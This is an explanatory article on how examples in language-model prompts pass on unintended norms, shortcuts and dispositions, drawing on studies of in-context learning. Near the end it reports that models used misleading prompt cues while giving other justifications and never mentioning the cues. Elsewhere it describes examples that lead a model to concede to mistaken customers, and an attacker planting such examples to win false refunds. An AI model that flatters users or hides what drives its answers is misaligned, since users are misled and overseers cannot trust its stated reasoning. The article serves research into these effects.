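# Unintended norms and dispositions carried by examples in language-model prompts

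## Background: how language models learn from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. People mostly use it by showing a model a few worked examples of a task, such as labelled product reviews, and then adding a new case. The model usually handles the new case in the same way. Developers use this to set a format, tone or method without further training, but examples can shift a model's values as well as its skills.

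### What a language model predicts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, between 0 and 1, of coming next. *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to". "Drink" and "study" should get sizeable probabilities and "aardvark" almost none. To write a reply, the software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

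The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Training begins with a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence produced by this one simple process.

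Researchers often want to know how likely a model was to give some particular answer, including an answer it never gave. They use negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model assigns to the answer:

NLL = −ln p

The unit is the nat. An answer at 2 nats has a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%. Zero nats means certainty, and a lower figure means a more likely answer. When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities multiply, so their nats add. Three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 45% give 0.69 + 0.51 + 0.80, or 2 nats. Long answers therefore have higher totals than short ones, so many studies report an average per token instead.

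The measure is useful because it detects changes that sampling would miss. Suppose a set of examples raises the chance of a rude reply from 0.1% to 1%. The negative log-likelihood of that reply falls from 6.9 to 4.6 nats, but someone who read twenty replies before and twenty after would probably see no rude ones. AI companies track the same kind of quantity, averaged over a fixed body of text, and call it log-perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures OpenAI has published for its own models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since.

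### A prompt with examples in it

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it starts its answer. A demonstration, also called an example or a shot, is a worked input and answer that comes before the real question. Here is a complete prompt with three demonstrations, on the same pattern as one in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers:

```
Label each review Positive, Negative or Neutral.

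Review: The kettle boils fast and looks lovely on the shelf.
Label: Positive

Review: It does the job, though the lid is stiff.
Label: Neutral

Review: The handle came off in the first week.
Label: Negative

Review: I bought a second one for my sister.
Label:
```

The prompt ends after the last "Label:", and the model predicts what comes next, as usual. After three blocks in the same format, nearly all of the probability should fall on the three label words, and most of that on "Positive". A current model would very likely classify this review correctly from the instruction alone, but without the demonstrations it might answer in a full sentence or add a reason. The demonstrations also show that a reviewer who is content but has a complaint counts as Neutral, which the instruction doesn't specify.

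Few-shot prompting became a standard method with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They pointed out that examples can clarify an ambiguous request. A request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" doesn't specify the columns or which records to include. Even a careful explanation may leave some of this unclear, but a single finished table shows what is wanted.

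The demonstrations don't change the model's weights. They change the input text, which changes the output probabilities, and once they are removed the model behaves as before. It is fair to ask whether this should be called "learning". Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, stresses this point because many practitioners use the term only where a model seems to learn something new. Labelling reviews is almost certainly recognition, given how many labelled reviews there are on the web. Applying a newly invented rule would be a better candidate for learning.

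Researchers do not agree on how in-context learning works. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it in general terms as pattern completion. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists attempts to explain it as Bayesian inference, linear regression, meta-learning (learning how to learn) and a hidden form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training.

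### Zero-shot, few-shot and many-shot

A zero-shot prompt contains the question, and usually an instruction, but no demonstrations. Researchers usually use it as the baseline, comparing answers to the same question with and without a set of examples to find out what effect the examples had. A one-shot prompt has one demonstration, a few-shot prompt has a handful to several dozen, and a many-shot prompt has hundreds or thousands. Papers often give the exact count, so "16-shot" means sixteen demonstrations.

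On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations (zero-shot), 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt (few-shot). The questions were no easier with demonstrations and the model had no new facts to draw on, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a clearer idea of what sort of answer was expected. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often grew with the size of the model. Even with examples, GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and with judging whether one sentence follows from another.

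How many demonstrations fit depends on the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. In mid-2023 several leading models still had windows of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the longest windows then grew about thirtyfold a year until mid-2025, when the longest held 10 million tokens. That pace has not lasted. Windows of a million tokens were available in early 2024, and *Context Drought*, a Latent Space newsletter piece, put the growth over the next two years at just under tenfold.

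OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. At 100 tokens per demonstration, GPT-6 Astra can take more than nine thousand demonstrations, compared with about twenty for GPT-3. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text.

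*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports tests on a version of Llama-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, with its context window extended to 80,000 tokens. Its performance kept rising past 2,000 demonstrations. More demonstrations may therefore keep changing a model's behaviour long after a person would have understood the task. Few developers write 2,000 examples by hand, but a model that works for hours as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, can fill its window with hundreds of its own earlier steps, even if nobody planned a many-shot prompt.

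### Base models and safety-trained models

A base model is a language model that has had only the prediction training described above. It will continue any text. If the prompt is a question, the continuation might be an answer, but it might equally be more questions, since questions often come in lists. Demonstrations were an early remedy, because after several question-and-answer pairs, the most likely continuation of a new question is an answer.

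Companies now deal with the problem by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data that changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning a chat model usually has two parts (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*). In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on conversations that show good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well generally.

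Fine-tuning on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot answers (those given without examples in the prompt), according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A safety-trained model therefore needs examples less to identify the task. It also starts with trained habits that a base model lacks, such as refusing certain requests. Experiments on a base model can show what examples add to plain prediction, but testing whether examples can override a trained habit requires a safety-trained model.

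### In-context learning compared with fine-tuning

The same examples can go into a prompt or a fine-tuning run. Examples in a prompt affect only the conversation they are in, while fine-tuning takes more effort and changes the model's weights, which affects every later conversation. These differences leave open whether a model learns the same thing both ways.

Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested what the models could do with it. Overall, in-context learning generalised more flexibly. One test was reversal, where a model that has met a relation in one direction has to state it in the other (from "Anna taught Ben" to "Ben's teacher was Anna"). Fine-tuned models tend to fail at this, although Lampinen and Chaudhry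 found cases where they succeeded because the fact was part of a larger structure of knowledge.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) got a different result with artificial languages. Models had to learn the grammar of an invented formal language, a set of strings that follow fixed rules and have no meaning. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. Fine-tuned models of different sizes and families also performed similarly, whereas the results of in-context learning varied widely, even within one family. To compare all the models fairly, the experiment used at most 32 examples in the prompt, far fewer than a long context window allows. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* found that prompts with thousands of demonstrations could perform nearly as well as fine-tuning on the same dataset, and sometimes better.

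These results fit together reasonably well. Fine-tuning seems better at teaching a model an exact pattern, while text in the prompt seems easier for a model to combine and extend. Because results vary between models, a finding about how examples affect one model may not apply to another.

### Message roles and where examples can sit

A chat model's prompt consists of messages, each with a role that marks its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's own replies. Tool messages hold the output of programs, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Many other companies have no separate developer role and let the application's builder write the system message.

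The model receives the messages as one long sequence, with special tokens marking where each one begins and ends. Training gives the roles their meaning. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, system text in training is authoritative and never contains requests for anything bad, assistant text is usually the model's own well-behaved output, and user and tool text comes from outside and may contain errors, rudeness or harmful requests.

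Examples can go in any of these places. OpenAI's guide for developers typically puts them in the developer message, as in the review prompt, but OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends the user message for task-specific examples. A developer can also invent a conversation, with sample inputs as user messages and the desired answers as assistant messages, and place it before the real question. The *Model Spec* explicitly allows for assistant messages that the assistant never produced. Anthropic's newer models don't let developers write the opening words of the next reply, but they still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

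Other examples get into the prompt without anyone choosing them. By the tenth question in a conversation, the prompt contains nine earlier questions with the model's answers, in the same form a developer would use for demonstrations. If those answers were careless or flattering, they now serve as examples of carelessness or flattery. Tool messages can bring in more examples, for instance when an agent opens a file of someone else's code and then has to add to it.

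OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives assistant and tool messages no authority, and says that a model's own earlier messages should not influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. That rule concerns instructions, but an example influences a model without instructing it, by making similar text more probable. A ranking of instructions has no obvious effect on that probability unless training has created one. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*.

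Both companies advise prompt writers to vary their examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends three to five examples, wrapped in tags so that Claude can tell them apart from instructions, and varied enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns".

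## Norms passed on by examples, on purpose and by accident

The clearest evidence that examples can carry values comes from researchers who wrote examples to fit values they had already chosen. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to make base models act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants using only a long prompt. The researchers wrote fourteen fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before the real conversation. The fictional assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, but none of the conversations shows it refusing to help with something dangerous.

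They then tested models of up to 52 billion parameters (weights) on about two hundred questions, each with a better and a worse answer. A model passed if it gave the better answer the higher value of

log [P(a|q) / P(a)]

where P(a|q) is the probability of answer a after question q, and P(a) is its probability without the question. Dividing by P(a) keeps an answer from winning just because it is a common thing to write. With the conversations in the prompt, models chose the better answer more often, and larger models gained more. Scores also rose on the harmlessness questions, although the conversations contained no refusals. An automated detector found less toxic language too, and when the text to be continued was already toxic, the reduction grew with model size. So the larger models did more than repeat what the fictional assistant had done. Someone that polite and careful would probably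 also decline to help with a crime, and their answers fit that character.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's output. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model, answer 1,000 questions, and checked how the base version would have ranked each token it chose. The base model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". A few well-written examples might therefore supply most of what fine-tuning adds. Their prompt, URIAL, has a system message with general rules, followed by three questions with carefully styled answers. One question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer explains the ethical problem, comforts the user and suggests better options.

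GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Llama-2-7b with | Helpful | Engaging | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.05 | 3.09 | 1.57 |
| Plainly written examples | 3.32 | 3.23 | 1.97 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.65 | 4.29 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.61 | 4.97 |
| Fine-tuning instead (Llama-2-7b-chat) | 4.10 | 4.70 | 5.00 |

We can't attribute all of the jump in safety to the examples, because URIAL's prompt also contains rules requiring harmless answers. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the examples and the rules by testing every subset of the three examples with and without the rules. More examples raised the scores for first answers, and the rules made no clear difference. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, measures how well a model follows instructions,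 so we still don't know how much the rules contributed to safety.

Zhao and colleagues were less impressed with URIAL overall. The official fine-tuned versions of most base models outscored it. On first answers, the fine-tuned Llama-3-70B scored 8.96 out of 10, while the base model with URIAL scored 7.71. Part of URIAL's success came from a setting that always picks the most likely token. With that setting, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

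### Side effects of good examples

Adding more examples made Mistral-7B-v0.2 worse at the follow-up questions in MT-Bench, and with enough examples it scored lower on them than the base model did with none. Zhao and colleagues think the likely reason is that every example ended after a single answer, though nobody had written the original examples to make models bad at conversation. When they extended the URIAL examples to two exchanges each, the follow-up score of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

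Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured side effects one example at a time. They had a base model answer a question q alone, giving output o, and again after an example c, giving output o_c. A judge model scored both outputs on some quality v, such as clarity. The effect of the example is

δ = v(o_c) − v(o)

averaged over many questions. An example that explained a French press in numbered steps raised clarity by 0.85 and helpfulness by 0.52, but made answers less engaging by 0.70. A formal letter to a landlord gave the largest gain in depth, 0.60, and cost 0.67 in clarity. A developer who chose the coffee example for its clarity would get duller answers as well, on questions that had nothing to do with coffee.

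### Task, norm and disposition

A task is the job the prompt's author wants done, such as answering customers' complaints. A norm is a standard that a set of examples implies for how to answer, such as "agree with the user". Social scientists often use the word more strictly. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes norms as shared standards that a community enforces, for instance by shutting out people who break them. A set of examples can imply a norm that nobody enforces.

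A disposition is a tendency that shows up on new questions, including ones unlike the examples. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) offers a way to measure one: rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each response expresses a trait, then average the ratings over the responses the model tends to give in that situation. The score has to reflect how the model handles the question, because a model prompted to express certain values can explain those values and neglect the question. *PICACO* (2025) calls this failure "fake alignment".

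Unintended transmission occurs when a model picks up a norm or disposition from examples whose author did not mean to request it. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of what else changes when a prompt asks for a particular style, acknowledges that "unintended" is subjective and selects its cases by measured effects. Such measurements can establish that a trait passed from the examples to the answers, but not whether the person who wrote the examples intended it.

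### Five replies and the rules they fit

Suppose a shop puts five old support replies in a prompt to show accuracy and a friendly tone. The customers had complained of a late parcel, a double charge, a broken zip, a failed discount code and a coat in the wrong colour, and all five were right. Each reply begins "You're right, and I'm sorry", then correctly explains what the shop will do. A manager checking the replies would find nothing wrong with them.

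At least four rules would produce all five replies. They come apart on new questions:

| Rule | A customer says the two-year warranty lasts three years | A student says that 7 × 8 is 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Concede when the facts support the customer | Corrects the customer | Corrects the student |
| Concede whenever a customer complains | Concedes | Corrects the student |
| Agree with whoever is writing | Concedes | Agrees |
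| Open with "You're right", then give the facts | "You're right", then a correction | "You're right", then a correction |

Even these two test questions can't distinguish "agree with whoever is writing" from "tell people what they would like to hear", because both rules give the same results. The rules would differ if someone submitted a bad poem and asked for an opinion.

The general problem is underdetermination, meaning that any finite set of examples fits many rules. We can count the rules in a simplified version of the shop, where three yes-or-no facts describe each complaint: whether the customer is right, whether the customer is polite, and whether the order cost more than £50. There are then 2³, or 8, kinds of complaint. A rule specifies whether to concede for each kind, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The customers in the examples are all right, so the examples can cover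 at most four of the eight kinds. Even if they cover all four, 2⁴, or 16, rules remain, and these differ only in how they treat customers who are wrong. More examples with customers who are right would not reduce that number, but one example in which the shop politely corrects a mistaken customer would cut it to eight.

Something besides the examples must therefore determine which rule a model follows, probably its training. The model may also infer the rule partly from the author's choice of these five examples. Experiments with ambiguous examples can show which rules a model tends to follow.

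Training can also instill dispositions that nobody intended. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that do well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, even though their designers specified the task correctly. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simple fine-tuning example in which every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training data, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to make it a general habit. The shop's prompt has no such instruction to account for the concession in every reply.

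### Other explanations for the same behaviour

If the shop's model now tells a mistaken customer that he is right, the examples may be the cause. But the model's training may lead it to concede to mistaken customers even without examples, or the model may be following an explicit instruction in the system message to keep customers happy.

The model may also have copied only some wording. If it writes "You're right" and then corrects the customer, it has copied the phrase but not the norm of conceding. Current models do carry wording over. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 can bring shorthand from its own reasoning, or from other agents, into a final answer for a reader who has never seen it.

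An attacker who wanted refunds on false claims could plant the same five replies, and the effect on the model could be identical. No test of the model can distinguish an attack from an accident, so doing that requires evidence about who wrote the examples and why.

### Controls

Three comparisons address the explanations that testing the model can settle. The simplest is the zero-shot baseline, which shows what the model would have done without the examples. Hua and colleagues subtract this baseline in their formula.

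A baseline can't show which feature of the examples caused a change, since adding examples also alters the length and format of the prompt. To isolate a trait, researchers need matched examples without it. The shop could keep the same complaints and solutions and remove only the concessions, leaving the system message unchanged. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired each piece of harmful advice with a safe piece on the same subject, within two words of the same length. With both versions, they gave a Gemini model the same instruction to continue in the style of the text. After harmful financial advice, 54.3% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none after the safe version. Since both prompts included the instruction, the harm in the advice must have made the difference.

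Matching works only if someone can find the trait and remove it. Anyone can see the concessions in the shop's replies, but in fine-tuning, a trait can be impossible to find and remove. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on those numbers, a copy of the same model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although the numbers never referred to owls.

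Asking a model questions outside the examples' topic tests whether it has picked up a broader disposition. Liu and colleagues started with 64 questions and removed every one that came near finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality or acute vulnerability, which left 35 on subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. Off-topic questions also help detect copied wording, because a stock phrase about refunds would look out of place in an answer about philosophy. Liu and colleagues found no effect in several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

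In an invented set of results for the shop, the model concedes to 10% of mistaken customers with no examples, 15% with the matched examples and 60% with the original five. Having any examples accounts for 5 percentage points of the increase, and the concessions account for the other 45. If the model also agrees with mistaken students more often after the original five than after the matched set, the examples have passed on a disposition that extends beyond customer support. Otherwise, they have still passed on a norm for dealing with customers.

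### An author who does not care

The definition is harder to apply when the author has no view about the trait. Perhaps the shop's developer copied the five replies from a folder and noticed that they all conceded, but neither wanted this nor objected to it.

Prompts often pass on small norms by accident. Anthropic notes that the formatting of a prompt may influence the formatting of the answer, and that removing markdown (the symbols that mark headings, bold text and lists) from a prompt can reduce markdown in the output. Most people who use markdown in a prompt presumably do so out of habit and have no opinion about whether the reply uses it.

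Wynn and colleagues had a newcomer model join a debate between two other models, which shared their answers only if the newcomer followed an unstated norm, such as including a certain symbol. The other two also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer models that followed the norm best also copied the most unenforced habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying has a downside. To see whether models would do the same, the researchers capped replies at 200 words and introduced habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before the answer. Under the cap, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all the newcomer models, as their replies filled up with useless material.

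These systems had an extra step that inferred the group's style or rules from transcripts and edited the newcomer's messages to fit, which may have encouraged overcopying. Without that step, a newcomer given a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to pick up even the enforced norm. Examples in a prompt evidently don't pass on everything they contain, but they can pass on a trait even when nobody, including the author, cares about it.

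If an author has no view about a trait, the trait should count as unintended under the definition, because he didn't mean to request it. This makes unintended transmission very common and mostly harmless. It matters when the author would object to the result, and his opinion of the examples doesn't reliably predict whether he would. The developer didn't mind the concessions in the five replies because all five customers were right, but he would probably mind a great deal if the model promised a third year of warranty to everyone who claimed to have one.

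## Shortcuts: rules that the examples fit by coincidence

The shop's five replies fit the rule "concede whenever a customer complains" only because all five customers happened to be right. Such a rule is called a shortcut, a simple rule that fits the examples by coincidence but differs from the intended task. Researchers can study shortcuts more precisely than most norms by writing examples that fit two rules, asking questions on which the rules disagree, and counting the answers that follow each rule.

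A model doesn't have to commit itself to either rule. If one rule gives "Positive" and the other "Negative", the word with the higher probability shows which rule had more influence on that question. Probability theory describes how an ideal learner would weigh rules A and B:

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both rules fit the examples equally well, the middle fraction equals 1, and the result depends only on the last fraction, which is how plausible each rule was beforehand relative to the other. For a language model, those starting odds must come mostly from training. Real models may not work this way, but the formula gives two testable predictions. When the examples fit both rules, training should determine which one the model follows, and a few examples that fit only one rule should overturn even a strong preference for the other.

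### Sixteen examples, two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models sixteen examples that fitted two rules equally well. One prompt labelled eight positive film reviews 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews 0, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then tested each model on 1,200 texts where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. A rule's score is the share of answers that match it, so the two scores add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference.

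They tested davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The figures show how often each model followed the standard rule for the dataset:

| Standard rule | Competing rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Sentiment of a review | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
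| Whether one sentence follows from another | Whether they share words | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Whether the answer to a question is yes | First word of the question ("is" or "do") | 39.8% | 79.7% |

As the formula predicts, training made a large difference. Both models almost ignored punctuation. But when judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model usually went by genre, while the fine-tuned model mostly followed the standard rule, perhaps because its fine-tuning had included similar tasks. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear overall preference between toxicity and competing features such as length.

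Si and colleagues then tried to make the models follow the competing rule. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful words, added an instruction, added a one-line explanation to each example, or swapped half of the examples for ones that fitted only the competing rule. They tried each change separately, and these are the average effects in percentage points:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
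|---|---|---|
| Meaningful label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half of the examples unambiguous | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The averages combine very different results for different rules. Unambiguous examples raised text-davinci-002's use of the film-or-restaurant rule from 7.6% to 99.3%, but raised its use of the punctuation rule only from 0.9% to 2.0%. The punctuation result contradicts the formula's other prediction. If an ideal learner assumes that 5% of examples are mislabelled, each example that contradicts the sentiment rule and fits the punctuation rule should divide the odds in favour of sentiment by 19 (0.95/0.05). Two such examples would turn odds of 99 to 1 into about 1 to 4. The model was given eight and still followed the sentiment rule 98% of the time. Adding explanations that named the punctuation mark only brought it to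 an even split between the two rules.

Some features may be hard for a model to pick out, as Si and colleagues suspect of shared words. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related failure when models had to infer an operation, such as addition, from examples, one of which was corrupted. The researchers speculate that models represent both the correct rule and the one the corrupted example suggests, then fail to settle on the correct one. So if the shop adds one reply to a mistaken customer, half as many rules fit its examples, but the model's behavior may not change.

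### Planted cues

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues that had nothing to do with the task. They used four labelled texts as examples and added a neutral sentence, "This is a shortcut", to those with one of the two labels. Then they added the same sentence to test texts whose correct label was the other one. Models that ignored the sentence would have lost no accuracy, but these OPT models, a family from Meta, lost a lot (in percentage points):

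| Parameters | Film reviews (SST2) | Film reviews (MR) | Product reviews | Offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 21.8 | 17.5 | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 27.4 | 17.4 | 58.6 | 20.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 20.1 | 49.2 | 25.1 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 | 32.2 |

When the sentence appeared only in the examples or only in the test texts, accuracy changed by at most a few points in nearly every case, so the losses came from the link between the sentence and the label.

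The results of Tang and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The largest model's score fell the most on three datasets but the least on product reviews, and the smaller models' losses showed no consistent trend with size. In another task, where the models had to extract a film director's name, a planted word lowered the smallest OPT model's score by 15.6 points and the largest's by 6.6.

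In another variation with eight examples, a cue that appeared in only one of them did more damage than a cue that appeared in half. Choosing the examples that gave the best accuracy on ordinary tests didn't help. Writing style also worked as a cue when the examples with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible. A developer is unlikely to add "This is a shortcut" to a real prompt, but could easily create a style cue by accident by taking all the good examples from one writer and all the bad ones from another.

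### Label frequency and order

The labels in the examples can form a pattern regardless of the inputs. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the same examples could move a small GPT-3 model's accuracy in classifying film reviews from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. The model was biased towards labels that appeared often (majority label bias) and labels that appeared near the end (recency bias). After three positive examples followed by one negative, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative. In a test of factual recall with four examples, half of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, when only about a quarter should have.

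These biases mostly shift all of the model's probabilities in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues could measure the shift and remove it. They put "N/A" where the review should go. After one negative example and then one positive, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" is neither. Their correction divides each label's probability by the one it gets after "N/A":

corrected score = P(label | examples, review) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

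If the model gives "Positive" a probability of 60% for a review, the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Newer studies still find that the order of examples matters. *Order Matters* (2025) stresses that it is hard to find an order that works well everywhere, and *SMMILE* (2025) reports recency bias in models that answer medical questions about images.

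Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested the extreme case of label imbalance. When all eight examples had the label "cat", six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters recognised descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced examples. Random labels reduced accuracy far less. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. A single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last but had no effect if it came first.

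The models could still tell dogs from cats. A language model computes its output in a series of layers, and in Llama-3.2-1B the middle layers still encoded the right answer almost perfectly before later layers overrode it. Liu also tested two instruction-tuned models. Without chat formatting, the gap between balanced and one-label examples was 52 to 87 points. Chat formatting reduced the gap to 18 points in the Llama model and reversed it in the Qwen model, so we can't assume that chat products behave like the base models.

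Uneven labels can also distort evaluations, because developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos, with four sample verdicts in the prompt. On the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, they compared its verdicts with those of human annotators:

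| Sample verdicts in the prompt | Judge accepts (NExT-QA) | Judge accepts (MSVD-QA) |
|---|---|---|
| One "Yes", three "No" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (two different sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three "Yes", one "No" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Mostly "Yes" examples made the judge far too lenient, but mostly "No" examples didn't make it too strict. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already leaned towards "Yes", so "Yes" examples had a large effect while "No" examples first had to offset that lean. Si and colleagues similarly found that their changes worked best where a model had no strong preference or already favoured the intended rule. The evidence is limited because Ahmad and colleagues had only one mostly-"Yes" set, which also contained a different mix of questions. Still, a single "Yes" example also led to more acceptances than a single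 "No" example. A grading prompt illustrated mainly with good answers could therefore inflate the scores.

### When the answer is always A

Multiple-choice questions allow an even simpler shortcut. If option A is correct in every example, the rule "always choose A" fits them all. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this pattern in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* and compared it with a mistake babies make. A baby who has found a toy under box A several times will often look there again, even after watching someone move it to box B.

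The researchers cut each question down to two options. They gave the models between 3 and 25 examples with the answer A, then asked a question with the answer B. These are the scores with 25 examples:

| Model | Maths: ordinary examples | Maths: always A | Common sense: ordinary examples | Common sense: always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36% | 6% | 92% | 62% |
| Llama3-70b | 28% | 24% | 92% | 90% |
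| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% | 28% | 94% | 92% |

Llama3-8b clearly followed the pattern on common-sense questions. The maths results are harder to interpret. Even after ordinary examples, both Llama models scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so something besides the pattern must have gone wrong. Qwen1.5-7b improved, perhaps because it favoured option B, which was always correct in the test. Averaged over four subjects, the smaller models lost a larger share of their accuracy (20.8%) than the larger ones (8.7%), the reverse of the trend Tang and colleagues reported. Having the models explain their answers reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

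Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to answer positions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, in position A, then in B, C and D. They measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores across the four positions. Five commonly used examples, not designed to mislead, widened the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap narrowed slightly for DeepSeek-V4 (8.1 to 7.2) and GPT-5.2 (3.6 to 2.2).

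Asking the models to think step by step, without examples, narrowed the gap for six of the eight. It widened DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 3.4 points and left GPT-5.2's at 3.6, but no model's gap was then much above 5 points. GPT-5.2's gap was 8.1 points when the prompt also included examples with worked reasoning. Li and colleagues didn't test prompts in which every example had the same answer, so a pattern without exceptions might still mislead the large models.

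### Whether models mention the shortcut

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is using a shortcut. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts. Models such as GPT-3.5 invented other justifications and didn't mention the cues, according to the summary in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025).

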